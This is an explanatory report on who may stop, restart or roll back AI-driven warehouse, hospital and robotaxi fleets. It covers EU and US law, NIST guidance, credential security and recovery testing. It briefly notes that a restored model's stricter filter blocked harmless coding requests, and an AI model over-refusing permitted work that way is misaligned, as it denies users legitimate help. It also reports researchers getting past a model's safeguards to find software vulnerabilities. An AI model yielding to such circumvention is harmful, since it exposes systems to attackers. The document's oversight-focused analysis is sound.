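Points 1.2.2 to 1.2.5 of Annex III to the European Union's machinery Regulation contain much of the same asymmetry between stopping and restarting. There, "operator" means a person working with the machine, not the organisation that uses it.

Under point 1.2.3, a machine may start only when someone deliberately uses a control meant for that purpose. This also applies to restarting after a stop, whatever its cause, and to significant changes in operating conditions. A switch from version 15 to version 14 could count as such a change, though the Regulation does not define the term. A machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. That exception could cover a restart after a late reply from a cloud model, but it would not cover one after an unexplained swing of the arm.

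Point 1.2.2 makes remote restarts harder. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must refuse to start while someone is. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away or prevent the start. A remote employee who can't see into the aisles therefore needs one of these safeguards to restart 40 arms. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops.

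Stop controls have priority over start controls under point 1.2.4. If the supervisor orders a stop while someone else orders a start, the arm must stay still. An emergency stop must hold until somebody deliberately releases it, and the release may permit a restart but not cause one. The stop controls must also be able to halt connected equipment, such as a conveyor that feeds the robots, if its continued operation could be dangerous. The same point allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include a humanoid crouching before its power goes off.

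Point 1.2.5 concerns machines with several operating modes that need different protective measures or work procedures. The selected mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop. The machine needs a selector that locks in each position, or another method that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator. A manufacturer could use key cards for this and have the machine refuse a supervisor's card after a deactivation.

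The Regulation governs how the controls work but does not require that particular limit. The operator and its suppliers decide which job role has the right to restart.

### What NIST says about responsibility for deactivation

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. In item MANAGE 2.4, NIST's *Manage*, part of the accompanying Playbook, recommends that organisations have mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also recommends that they assign responsibilities for this and make sure people understand them.

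NIST's suggested actions include setting incident thresholds for deactivation, preserving evidence, reviewing root causes, and setting criteria for redeploying corrected components. NIST also recommends working out how a deactivation would affect other systems and planning a backup. In the warehouse, that means checking whether the packing stations can cope when picking stops.

MANAGE 2.4 does not specify which role should hold each responsibility, or recommend that fewer people be allowed to restart a function than to stop it. An authority table would cover both points. NIST is updating the Framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording of MANAGE 2.4 may change.

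### False alarms

A monitor can be right to stop robots even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose one robot-hour in 10,000 contains a dangerous fault, the monitor catches 90% of these, and it raises a false alarm in one harmless robot-hour in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 8%.

Only about 8% of alarms are real, but that is far above the 0.5% threshold. The fleet works 640 robot-hours a day, so staff would deal with about five alarms a week.

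Supervisors may get used to restarting the robot without looking. A short, fixed check of the gripper, cameras and recent motion makes each false alarm less disruptive without weakening the monitor. If the same robot triggers three alarms in one shift, the supervisor should lose the right to restart it and call the safety lead. The monitor should still stop a single arm that swings at a person, but it should need stronger evidence, such as alarms from several robots, before it pauses all 40.

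Communication faults also cause false alarms. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot turns off its motor power if an endpoint fails to check in. Each extra endpoint gives another person a way to stop the robot, but also adds a connection that can fail. If each link drops once in 100 shifts, five endpoints will cause an unnecessary stop in about one shift in 20. A button on the robot avoids this because it needs no network.

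### Pressure to keep running

The threshold also depends on who bears the costs. Suppose the supervisor's bonus reflects the full cost of lost picks but only a twentieth of the cost of an injury. Her threshold is then 500/5,000, or 10%, twenty times what it should be. Even a careful supervisor may then leave the arms running when she should pause them. The operator can reduce this distortion by not counting picks lost during safety stops against her output.

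SHRM lists other reasons why people don't use their authority to stop work, including being new, feeling intimidated and hearing from colleagues that the job has always been done this way. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that the decision to stop depends on the context of the work as well as the worker's willingness.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that decisions to stop were common and were mostly about how to do the work rather than about preventing accidents. Procedures rarely led people to stop. The study was not about robots, but it suggests that a poster saying "anyone may stop" will achieve little. A supervisor will probably act sooner if she can send bags to human pickers with one command than if she can only shut down picking during the busiest hour.

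### When the manufacturer disables robots that a site depends on

A manufacturer may see a pattern in data from hundreds of sites before staff at any one site notice a fault. But it usually doesn't know what problems a stop would cause at each site.

Suppose a manufacturer finds a braking fault in robots that carry medicines around a hospital. The fault has a 2% chance of causing a 100,000-euro injury there before it is repaired. If the manufacturer assumes that a stop costs 500 euros, it will disable the robots at once. But the hospital knows that a sudden stop during a medicine round would cost 10,000 euros, so stopping then is justified only if the chance of injury is above 10%. With two hours' notice, porters can take over and a stop costs 1,000 euros. This lowers the threshold to 1%, so stopping the robots is justified.

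The manufacturer should normally send the hospital its evidence and a deadline before stopping a function. Once notice arrives, the robots can refuse new jobs, finish the current round at low speed and then park. A hospital veto without a deadline would be dangerous, because the hospital has its own reasons to keep the robots running. If the danger is immediate, the manufacturer should be able to stop the function without notice, but the robots must still put their loads down safely.

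The contract should prevent the manufacturer from using this channel to collect unpaid bills or enforce an expired licence. Otherwise, staff who suspect a commercial motive may look for ways around a genuine safety stop. NIST advises organisations to check their contingency plans for critical third-party AI systems. For the hospital, that means checking that it has enough porters and that they can use a current list of deliveries without the robots' software.

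### When a supplier withdraws a hosted model

A supplier can also lose the legal right to provide a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general AI model rather than a robot policy, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order arrived on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

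The government therefore decided to exclude foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone else because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The company complied but disagreed, arguing that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities. This account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which also said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

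Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) reports that the order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, but customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

A robot that used such a model to interpret orders would have lost it within hours. A notice period in the contract would not have helped, because the supplier had no notice either. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator could have switched to one it had already tested with its robots. An operator that began testing on 12 June might have needed most of the 18 days.

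Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter to the restored service. The filter blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed blocked requests to an older model. A robot's operator should treat a model that returns with such changes as a new release, which the safety lead must approve before the robots use it.

### Stolen remote credentials

Pausing and restarting robots should require separate credentials, and the restart credential needs much stronger protection. A thief with the pause credential can stop the warehouse's output, which costs 500 euros an hour, but a thief with the restart credential can move an arm while a technician's hand is in the gripper. If a restart requires both an online approval and a physical key at the site, an attacker abroad who has stolen every password still cannot start an arm.

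The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. Remote-controlled machines must respond only to signals from the intended control units. A stolen credential can make a false command look as if it came from the right unit, so the operator also has to watch for unusual commands. An alarm that sounds when one account pauses more than five robots in a minute would expose an attack meant to disrupt production, and it would not delay a genuine stop.

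During such an attack, the safety lead may disconnect the site from remote control. This also prevents remote staff from stopping a robot, so people on site must first be ready to watch the machines.

An attacker may do more damage by changing who has authority. On Spot, setting a new stop configuration removes all previously registered endpoints and, as Boston Dynamics explains, cuts motor power. But the attacker could then register only their own endpoint, and the software stop on the site's tablet would no longer stop the robot. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot remotely, lets customers withhold permission to edit this configuration. In the warehouse, changing the authority table or the list of credentials should require two people, at least one of them on site.

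If a credential may have been stolen, the operator should cancel it and keep the affected functions off. The safety lead then compares each robot's version, speed limits and list of authorised users with the approved records, because the attacker may have changed a setting that has no effect until the arm next moves.

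## What the law requires and what regulators can order

An authority table sets out who may stop or restart the warehouse robots, but it binds only the firms that agreed to it. When a robot turns out to be unsafe, the law determines who must act, regardless of the contracts. The firm with that legal duty is often not the one that can act fastest.

### Who must correct an unsafe robot in the EU

The European Union's machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers warehouse robots, factory arms and legged inspection robots. It excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law, such as robotaxis, but covers machinery mounted on them, such as an arm bolted to a delivery van. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion probably applies to a robot vacuum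 cleaner. It is less clear whether it applies to a humanoid that folds laundry at home, because the Regulation does not define a household appliance.

A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot does not conform must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the manufacturer must also immediately tell the national authorities what is wrong and what it has done about it. Importers have the same duties, and distributors must make sure that somebody takes one of these corrective actions.

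Withdrawal keeps robots that are still in the supply chain from reaching users, and a recall brings back robots that users already have. Sending version 14 to the 40 warehouse robots could bring them into conformity without a withdrawal or recall, if version 14 meets the requirements. The duty depends on whether a machine already on the market "is" in conformity, so the wording gives little support to a manufacturer who argues that its robots conformed on the day of sale and that only a later update made them unsafe.

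Of the warehouse's four firms, the manufacturer is most clearly bound by the Regulation. The integrator may also count as a manufacturer if it joins several machines into an assembly that works as a whole. The model supplier has its own duties if it separately sells software with a safety function, such as a collision predictor, but probably not if it supplies only a picking policy. The operator is not on the Regulation's list of responsible businesses. Its duties to its staff come from worker-protection law, which the Regulation largely leaves to the member states.

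The manufacturer may therefore have to correct a model that it can neither retrain nor replace. The authorities will hold the manufacturer responsible whether or not the model supplier helps, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide an earlier version or a fix immediately.

### What EU authorities can order

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale and in use. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a robot endangers people must evaluate it. If the robot breaks the rules, the authority must require corrective action by a deadline that reflects the risk. If the manufacturer misses the deadline or the risk remains, the authority must ban or restrict the robot's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object.

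Authorities can act against a robot even if it meets every requirement. This matters for learned policies because a model can pass every prescribed test and still behave dangerously with one kind of bag. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt a decision that applies immediately.

The Regulation does not mention rollback or deactivation, but "appropriate and proportionate corrective action" is broad enough to include both. Since July 2023, the authorities' powers under the Regulation have also covered machines sold under the old directive, so they do not have to wait until 2027 to act.

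### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop such a system. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply with the Act. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 26 would have mattered most to a warehouse, because it binds the robot's operator directly.

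The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of this arrangement by moving the machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. Articles 14, 20 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a Section B product, although the Act's classification rule and a few provisions on testing and transition still do.

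The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that represents occupational-safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

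The legislators wanted to remove overlaps between the two laws while keeping a consistent level of protection. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 20, which may make little difference because the machinery Regulation has its own duty to correct. It also omits Article 26, which leaves a real gap because nothing on the list obliges the Commission to make a warehouse operator suspend a dangerous function.

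The new requirements may also apply to fewer robots than their name implies. A component can make an AI system high-risk if its purpose is to protect people or if its failure endangers them. A picking policy could meet the second test, because a malfunction can swing an arm at a worker. But the system is high-risk only if the product also requires an outside conformity assessment. For machinery with machine learning, the Regulation requires one only where "self-evolving" software performs a safety function. On this reading, the delegated act would cover many learned collision predictors but few picking policies.

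The AI Act's own duties still reach some other robots:

| Robot or function | Do Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Picking by a warehouse robot | No | – |
| Learned collision predictor in that robot | No; the delegated act should cover it | By 2 August 2028 |
| Patrol robot that identifies people remotely by their faces | Yes, for the identification but not for the walking | 2 December 2027 |
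| Surgical robot with an AI safety component, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | Yes, unless the Commission limits Articles 14 or 20 | 2 August 2028 |
| Robotaxi | No; vehicle law was already in Section B | – |

Another part of the omnibus may limit the duties that apply to surgical robots. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where sectoral laws already protect people equally well, so that the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply twice. Those articles cover oversight and correction, but not the deployer's duty to suspend use.

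Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a hospital's surgical robot went on sale in 2027 and received a heavily redesigned AI model in 2029, the full duties would then apply. The European Union does not say whether the exemption returns if the hospital goes back to the old model. A manufacturer could therefore have a legal reason to keep an old version in use even when a redesigned one would be safer.

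### Can a rollback turn the operator into a manufacturer?

Under Article 18 of the machinery Regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it meets all the conditions in Article 3(16).

Suppose the manufacturer named version 14 as the rollback version, assessed its risks on the current hardware and signed the manifest. At one site, the operator switches the robots back to version 14, as the manufacturer intended. At another, no copy of version 14 survives, so a technician installs version 12 from a scrapped robot's disk. Version 12 swings the arm out over the aisle on its way to the tray, so the robot needs an extra scanner wired into the safety controller to protect passers-by.

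| Condition in Article 3(16) | Planned return to version 14 | Improvised return to version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A physical or digital change after the sale | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it | No | Yes |
| It creates a new hazard or increases a risk | Not if the assessment was right | Yes |
| It requires guards or protective devices that mean changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | No | Yes |
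| Substantial modification | No | Yes |

The second operator now has to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and declare on its sole responsibility that the robots conform. It can assess the conformity of an ordinary picking robot itself, but it needs an outside body if the change affects a self-evolving safety function. Keeping version 14 would have avoided this work, which is a lot to take on during a breakdown.

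A dangerous rollback can still fall outside the definition. For example, the technician might install version 14's weights with version 15's scaling file, causing the gripper to sink towards a colleague's hand. The manufacturer did not plan this, and it creates a new hazard. But installing the right scaling file removes the hazard without a new guard, so the last condition is probably not met and the operator does not become a manufacturer.

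Importers and distributors face a stricter test under Article 17. They count as manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected". A distributor's technician who made the same scaling mistake would probably make his employer take on a manufacturer's full duties, although the warehouse's own technician would not.

The test applies to updates as well as rollbacks. If a separate model supplier releases version 15 and the robot's manufacturer never planned for it, the update is also an unplanned change. The manufacturer should therefore include the supplier's releases in its own risk assessment, along with the versions the robots may return to.

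Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* calls the definition a welcome clarification, since the old directive left national bodies, manufacturers and integrators to judge for themselves. Much still depends on what counts as foreseeing or planning a change. A manual might say only that users can restore earlier software, or the manufacturer might have tested a specific version on a specific gripper. It is much safer to rely on a tested combination. If only tested combinations count as planned, the 12 robots whose new grippers the manifest excludes would fall outside the plan, even for version 14.

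Official guidance may settle this, but it was not ready in spring 2026. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reviews changes to the official guide. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records "slow progress" and two meetings on substantial modification.

### Why a software change can be a recall in the United States

Under US vehicle law, a fix for a safety defect is a recall even if the car never goes to a garage. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA, notify the owners and fix it free of charge. The law covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts, so a fault in driving software can qualify. A rollback that removed such a defect would be a recall remedy even if it took 15 minutes, but rolling back a version that only chose slow routes would not be.

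A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it exists, but this deadline does not apply to the repair. Waymo's safety board decided on the flood recall on 24 April 2026, and NHTSA dates the company's report to 1 May, the last day allowed.

In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA recorded Waymo's restrictions as an interim remedy and, with no final one ready, required:

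- an amended report describing the final remedy
- a draft of any letter to owners at least five days before mailing
- copies of other notices about the recall within five days
- eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones

The reports continue for about five years, even though a software update can reach a whole fleet in weeks. The letter sets no date for the final remedy and does not order the cars off the road.

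In a second letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA also accepts a restriction as the interim measure. It does not ask for an amended report, probably because Waymo had already said that the new software would detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

NHTSA did not have to order either restriction, but it can order a recall if it decides, after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, that a vehicle has a safety defect.

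### US workplace and consumer robots

Workplace robots have no close equivalent. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than the firms that make their machines. An employer must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can fine an employer that doesn't and set a deadline for removing the hazard. If the danger is imminent and the employer will not act, OSHA must ask a federal court to order a stop.

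If the warehouse were in the United States, OSHA could therefore act against the operator, while an EU product-safety authority would start with the manufacturer. An OSHA order may protect the people around these 40 robots, but it does not make the supplier withdraw version 15 from other customers. Employers must report deaths to OSHA within eight hours, and amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions within 24. They do not have to report near misses, even if the arms swing close to people for a week.

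The rules for consumer robots are closer to those for cars. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission can order them to notify buyers and to offer a repair, a replacement or a refund, though it usually negotiates a voluntary recall. For a home robot, the repair could be restoring an earlier version of the software. The Commission's authority does not cover motor vehicles or machines sold only for industrial use, so the same software fault could lead to a recall of a home robot but not of a factory model.

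### China's suspension of Baidu's service and of new permits

China's regulators responded to the Wuhan outage of March 2026 by restricting permission to operate and expand. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Baidu's Apollo Go stopped taking commercial orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April, the day after the cars stalled. It is unclear whether Baidu initially stopped by choice or on an official order. By late April the service was suspended while local authorities investigated, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

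The same report, which Reuters could not verify at the time, says that China had also stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, starting pilot projects or entering new cities. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) also describes the halt. The rival companies Pony.ai and WeRide kept operating despite the halt, according to Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026). The industry ministry and two other bodies met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review, as Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports from Bloomberg.

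The permit freeze has ended in at least some cities. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said permits were returning gradually after the review finished in late June. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

It is less certain whether Baidu's Wuhan service has fully returned. Residents filmed its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网 relayed a report that passengers could order rides in three districts. This would be only a partial return, because the suspension had covered the whole city.

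Regulators can impose a permit freeze before anyone knows the cause of a failure. But a freeze also holds back companies whose software has no known fault, and it doesn't fix the cars already licensed. The authorities also haven't published what Baidu had to change before its cars could return. Competitors can read in Waymo's recall filing why its cars drove into closed lanes and check their own software for the same fault, but they have no comparable account of Baidu's outage in Wuhan.

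## Testing the recovery path

An EU authority can give a robot's manufacturer a deadline for making the robot safe. Rolling back to version 14 helps meet that deadline only if the robots can still run it, and a stored copy is weak evidence that they can. A matching hash shows only that the files have not changed since August. Version 14 may still fail with a new camera or be unable to read this week's item records, and perhaps no one on duty tonight knows how to order the rollback. The operator can find out by rolling back on a day when nothing is wrong.

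### When recovery itself fails

In October 2025, some Jeep plug-in hybrids began to lose power on the road after an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) explains that the update could disrupt communication between two of the car's computers, and that the one controlling the hybrid drive could then reset while the car was moving. WardsAuto dates the update to 10 October. FCA US, the manufacturer, opened its investigation on 14 October, and NHTSA told it the same day that it had received more than 200 complaints. Electrek reports that some owners needed a tow to a dealer, and that several dealers knew nothing about the update.

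FCA US's interim measure was an "update to the backend policy", apparently a change on its own servers. In its filing of 17 October, which covers 24,238 cars, FCA US describes the final remedy as still under development and does not mention returning to the earlier software. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it offers to notify them when remedy parts become available. Nothing suggests that FCA US tried a rollback and failed. But a change on a server may not help a car that no longer starts, so a recovery test has to include robots that cannot connect.

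Withdrawing a bad update may not repair the machines that already have it, as a larger failure on ordinary computers showed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the release at 04:09 UTC and the reversal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but more than 8 million Windows systems went into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Staff had to repair the first ones by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows installations were online by 29 July, ten days after the reversal.

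Customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind the latest version of CrowdStrike's program. That choice did not apply to the faulty file, which was configuration data that CrowdStrike delivered separately. The program expected 20 input fields but the file supplied 21, and a logic error in the checking software let the file through. The warehouse robots have the same weakness if the supplier can change a prompt or a scaling file without issuing a new release bundle. A recovery test should therefore cover every way a change can reach a robot.

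### What Lonkar proposes

In his November 2026 paper on software agents that change themselves, Lonkar treats rollback as a procedure that a team tests before the new version goes into use. His checklist also covers restoring stored data and correcting effects outside the agent. In the warehouse, version 15 may have recorded a torn bag in the stock system as packed and ready. Switching back to version 14 leaves that entry in place, so the test should include finding and correcting a few false entries. Some effects, such as crushed goods, are permanent, and Lonkar advises teams to identify these before switching on the new version.

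He also wants every trial of a new version to have a stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. The program that stops the trial must be independent of the version being tested.

Lonkar's experiments simulate a statistical rule for accepting updates and do not include a rollback, but one of them is relevant to recovery tests. The simulated updates were worse than the current version by 0.10, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but the evaluator overrated them by 0.25, so they looked 0.15 better. Lonkar's rule corrects for this by measuring the evaluator's error on a separate sample. When that sample was unrepresentative and showed an error of only 0.05, the updates still looked 0.10 better after the correction. The rule accepted at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 simulated campaigns, even though each sample had 100,000 observations. Similarly, thousands of test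 picks with August's boxes would not show that version 14 can handle November's bags.

### Five tests, from the bench to the fleet

The tests start where a failure does the least harm. If a test fails, the operator should correct the cause and repeat the test before going on.

#### Restore on a bench

A technician takes an empty disk, the archived bundle and the written instructions, and gets version 14 running on a spare arm. The technician should be someone who did not write the instructions, because the writer will fill gaps from memory without noticing. The restore passes if every hash matches the manifest, the engine loads, and stored camera images produce the recorded motions, in millimetres.

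A script can then repeatedly switch the bench computer from version 15 to version 14. At five minutes for each restart and health check, 60 switches take five hours. The technician should also set the computer's clock a year ahead to check whether an expired certificate would block the old release.

#### Restore one robot with current data

The next test uses a working robot in a closed aisle, with the current map and stock, the robot's own calibration, and a copy of the item records that version 15 wrote. Version 14 must read those records and keep the lower speed limit that the operator set after the September injury.

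The robot must also do its job. Suppose version 14 succeeded in 95% of picks in August. The robot makes 430 picks, which takes about seven hours, and passes if no more than 30 fail. With this limit, a robot that still succeeds 95% of the time would wrongly fail about 3% of tests, and one that has fallen to 90% would wrongly pass about 2%. The robot also fails if it touches anything it should not, or if the safety controller stops it more often than it did in August.

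A pick should count only if the item is intact in the tray when the job ends. In a simulated peg task by Qin and colleagues, a single policy still held the goal position at the end in 73% of the attempts that reached it. When four policies took turns on a fixed schedule, the figure was 2%. A test that scored each attempt when it first reached the goal would have missed most of that difference.

#### Cut the power and the network

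The tester now interrupts the switch on purpose, at each of the moments below.

| Moment | What to cut | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| During a download | Power; network | The robot keeps its current version and can download again |
| While writing to the idle slot | Power | The current version starts, and the half-written one cannot |
| After each change to the boot settings | Power | One complete version starts |
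| During the restored version's first start | Power | The robot tries again, or returns to the other slot |
| While converting item records | Power; network | The original records stay readable |
| Before the robot reports its version | Power; network | The arm stays blocked, and the fleet server sends no jobs |

Cutting the power ten times at each of the six moments gives 60 trials, and cutting the network ten times at three of them gives 30 more. The robot passes if it never runs a mixture of two versions, never moves its arm before its checks are complete, and can still pick afterwards.

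Cutting power at random would usually miss the most dangerous moments. If writing a boot setting takes 10 milliseconds and the whole installation takes five minutes, a random cut hits that write about once in 30,000 tries. Test code from the chip designer Arm (2022) instead shuts a device down after each write to its update records, then checks that it can start. TrustedFirmware, which hosts the code of the open-source bootloader MCUboot, has a simulator that counts the memory operations in an undisturbed upgrade, so testers know how many points there are to interrupt.

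MCUboot once had a fault that appeared only when two failures combined. It runs on small controllers, such as one inside a gripper, and can block downgrades with a stored minimum version number. That number should rise only after a new version has been shown to work. TrustedFirmware's *boot*, a note on the correction, explains that if power failed during an upgrade, MCUboot finished the upgrade at the next start and raised the number immediately. If the new version was faulty, the device could not return to the old one and might have had nothing left to run.

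The fault had not appeared in the project's simulator because the old and new test versions had the same version number. The warehouse should therefore test with the real release files and make version 15 fail after both clean and interrupted installations.

Nordic Semiconductor's *MCUboot release notes* list two more fixes of this type. A restart while the device was erasing a temporary storage area could leave it unable to start. A watchdog timer could also expire during a long erase and prevent updates altogether.

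Microchip's *Recovery on Programming Failure* describes a programmable chip that reloads a fallback image after a power failure. If the chip is still blank after that, it sends no signal, and somebody has to intervene. The tester should therefore leave the robot dead after at least one power cut and measure how long the fleet server takes to report it missing.

#### Switch the model off in every state

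The fallback table has four rows, for a robot that is idle, driving, reaching into a shelf or holding a box. The tester triggers the fallback in each row in two ways, by disabling the model and by cutting the connection, for a total of eight cases. Sixty trials of each case come to 480 trials, or 24 robot-hours at three minutes a trial. In half of the trials that disable the model, the tester should freeze the model's program instead of closing it, because a frozen program may look from outside as if it is still working.

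A soft dummy takes the place of a person, and the boxes contain weights. The robot passes a trial if it:

- reaches the safe state in the table without dropping the box or touching the dummy
- stops within 1.6 m from 1.5 m/s, or within 2.7 m when the tester has halved its braking
- stays still when the connection returns
- completes a normal pick after an authorised restart

The last condition catches a fallback that leaves the robot safe but useless, perhaps with a jammed gripper. The tester should also try a full tray and a snagged bag, because the robot cannot finish its programmed motion in either case.

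#### Roll back part of the fleet

Six robots in different aisles then return to version 14 during an ordinary shift. They should be back at work within 15 minutes, the time assumed in the fleet plan, and together make another 430 picks with no more than 30 failures. The fleet server must track which version each robot runs and assign it jobs accordingly. The operator also tries to install version 14 on a robot with the new gripper, and that robot must reject it.

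Afterwards the six robots go back to version 15. The two switches take 15 minutes each and together reduce the fleet's output for the day by 180 picks, or less than 0.5%.

A test with six robots cannot reveal a problem that appears only when 40 need help at once. After San Francisco's power cut, the engineer Philip Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations. The warehouse can test for this problem after closing time by cutting the network to all 40 robots while they drive. The test will show how many can park by themselves and how quickly two assistants can free the rest.

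### An unannounced exercise

A robot that can switch back in 15 minutes may still wait hours for someone to order the switch. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power cut and spent almost three hours on the line. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The mayor could not reach the company at first. When he got through to its co-chief executive, he demanded a halt to the service, and the company complied.

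An exercise can expose such delays before a real fault occurs. For example, on an evening when the safety lead is at home, the organiser feeds a false fault report into the monitoring system and a colleague times the response. Commands reach only six robots in a closed aisle, so a wrong decision cannot stop the warehouse.

| Interval | From | To | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Fault report appears | Supervisor pauses the six robots | 2 minutes |
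| Reach | First call | A person with authority answers | 10 minutes |
| Decide | Answer | Decision | 15 minutes |
| Act | Decision | Robots confirm the order | 5 minutes |

In a real fault that affected the whole fleet, the robots would lose 1,200 picks during the 30 minutes allowed after the pause. Timing each step separately shows where some of those picks could be saved. The team may need another deputy if the "reach" step is slow, while a slow "decide" step may mean that the safety lead could not see the pick records from home.

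If three people can act as safety lead and each has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, calling them in turn reaches someone within 15 minutes 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). The ten-minute limit leaves time to try only the first two, so the chance of meeting it is 96% (1 − 0.2²). These figures assume that the three people miss calls independently, which would not be true if they were all at a staff party or the mobile network failed.

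The exercise also has to test judgement. If every scenario ends in a rollback, people will learn to order one without examining the evidence. In some exercises the evidence should point to dirty lenses, so that the right decision is to clean them and keep version 15. The supervisor should also try to restart the robots after a deactivation, and the system must block the attempt. If a rollback needs the supplier's signed permission, someone should request it on a weekend to check that the supplier can provide it then.

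Unannounced exercises may lead staff to treat real alarms as drills. The operator can reduce this risk by holding only two or three a year, telling staff that exercises will happen but not when, and agreeing on a phrase that means the danger is real.

### How much a run of successes shows

The calculation that showed how little 20 clean picks prove works for any number of trials. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still possible at 95% confidence is given by:

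(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For larger values of *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty switches on the bench without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 20. At that rate, a rollback of all 40 robots would leave two of them stuck on average, and the chance of at least one getting stuck would be 87%. Even at a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 33%. The operator can accept this risk if a stuck robot stays still and a technician is available to repair it by hand. A restored robot that moves unexpectedly is far worse, and 300 trials without such a movement are not enough to comfortably rule out a rate of one in every 100 switches.

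One failure in 60 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%. With one failure, the tester needs 473 trials instead of about 300 to show a rate below 1%. It is usually better to find the cause, correct it and restart the count from zero. Restarting without a correction would only hide the failure.

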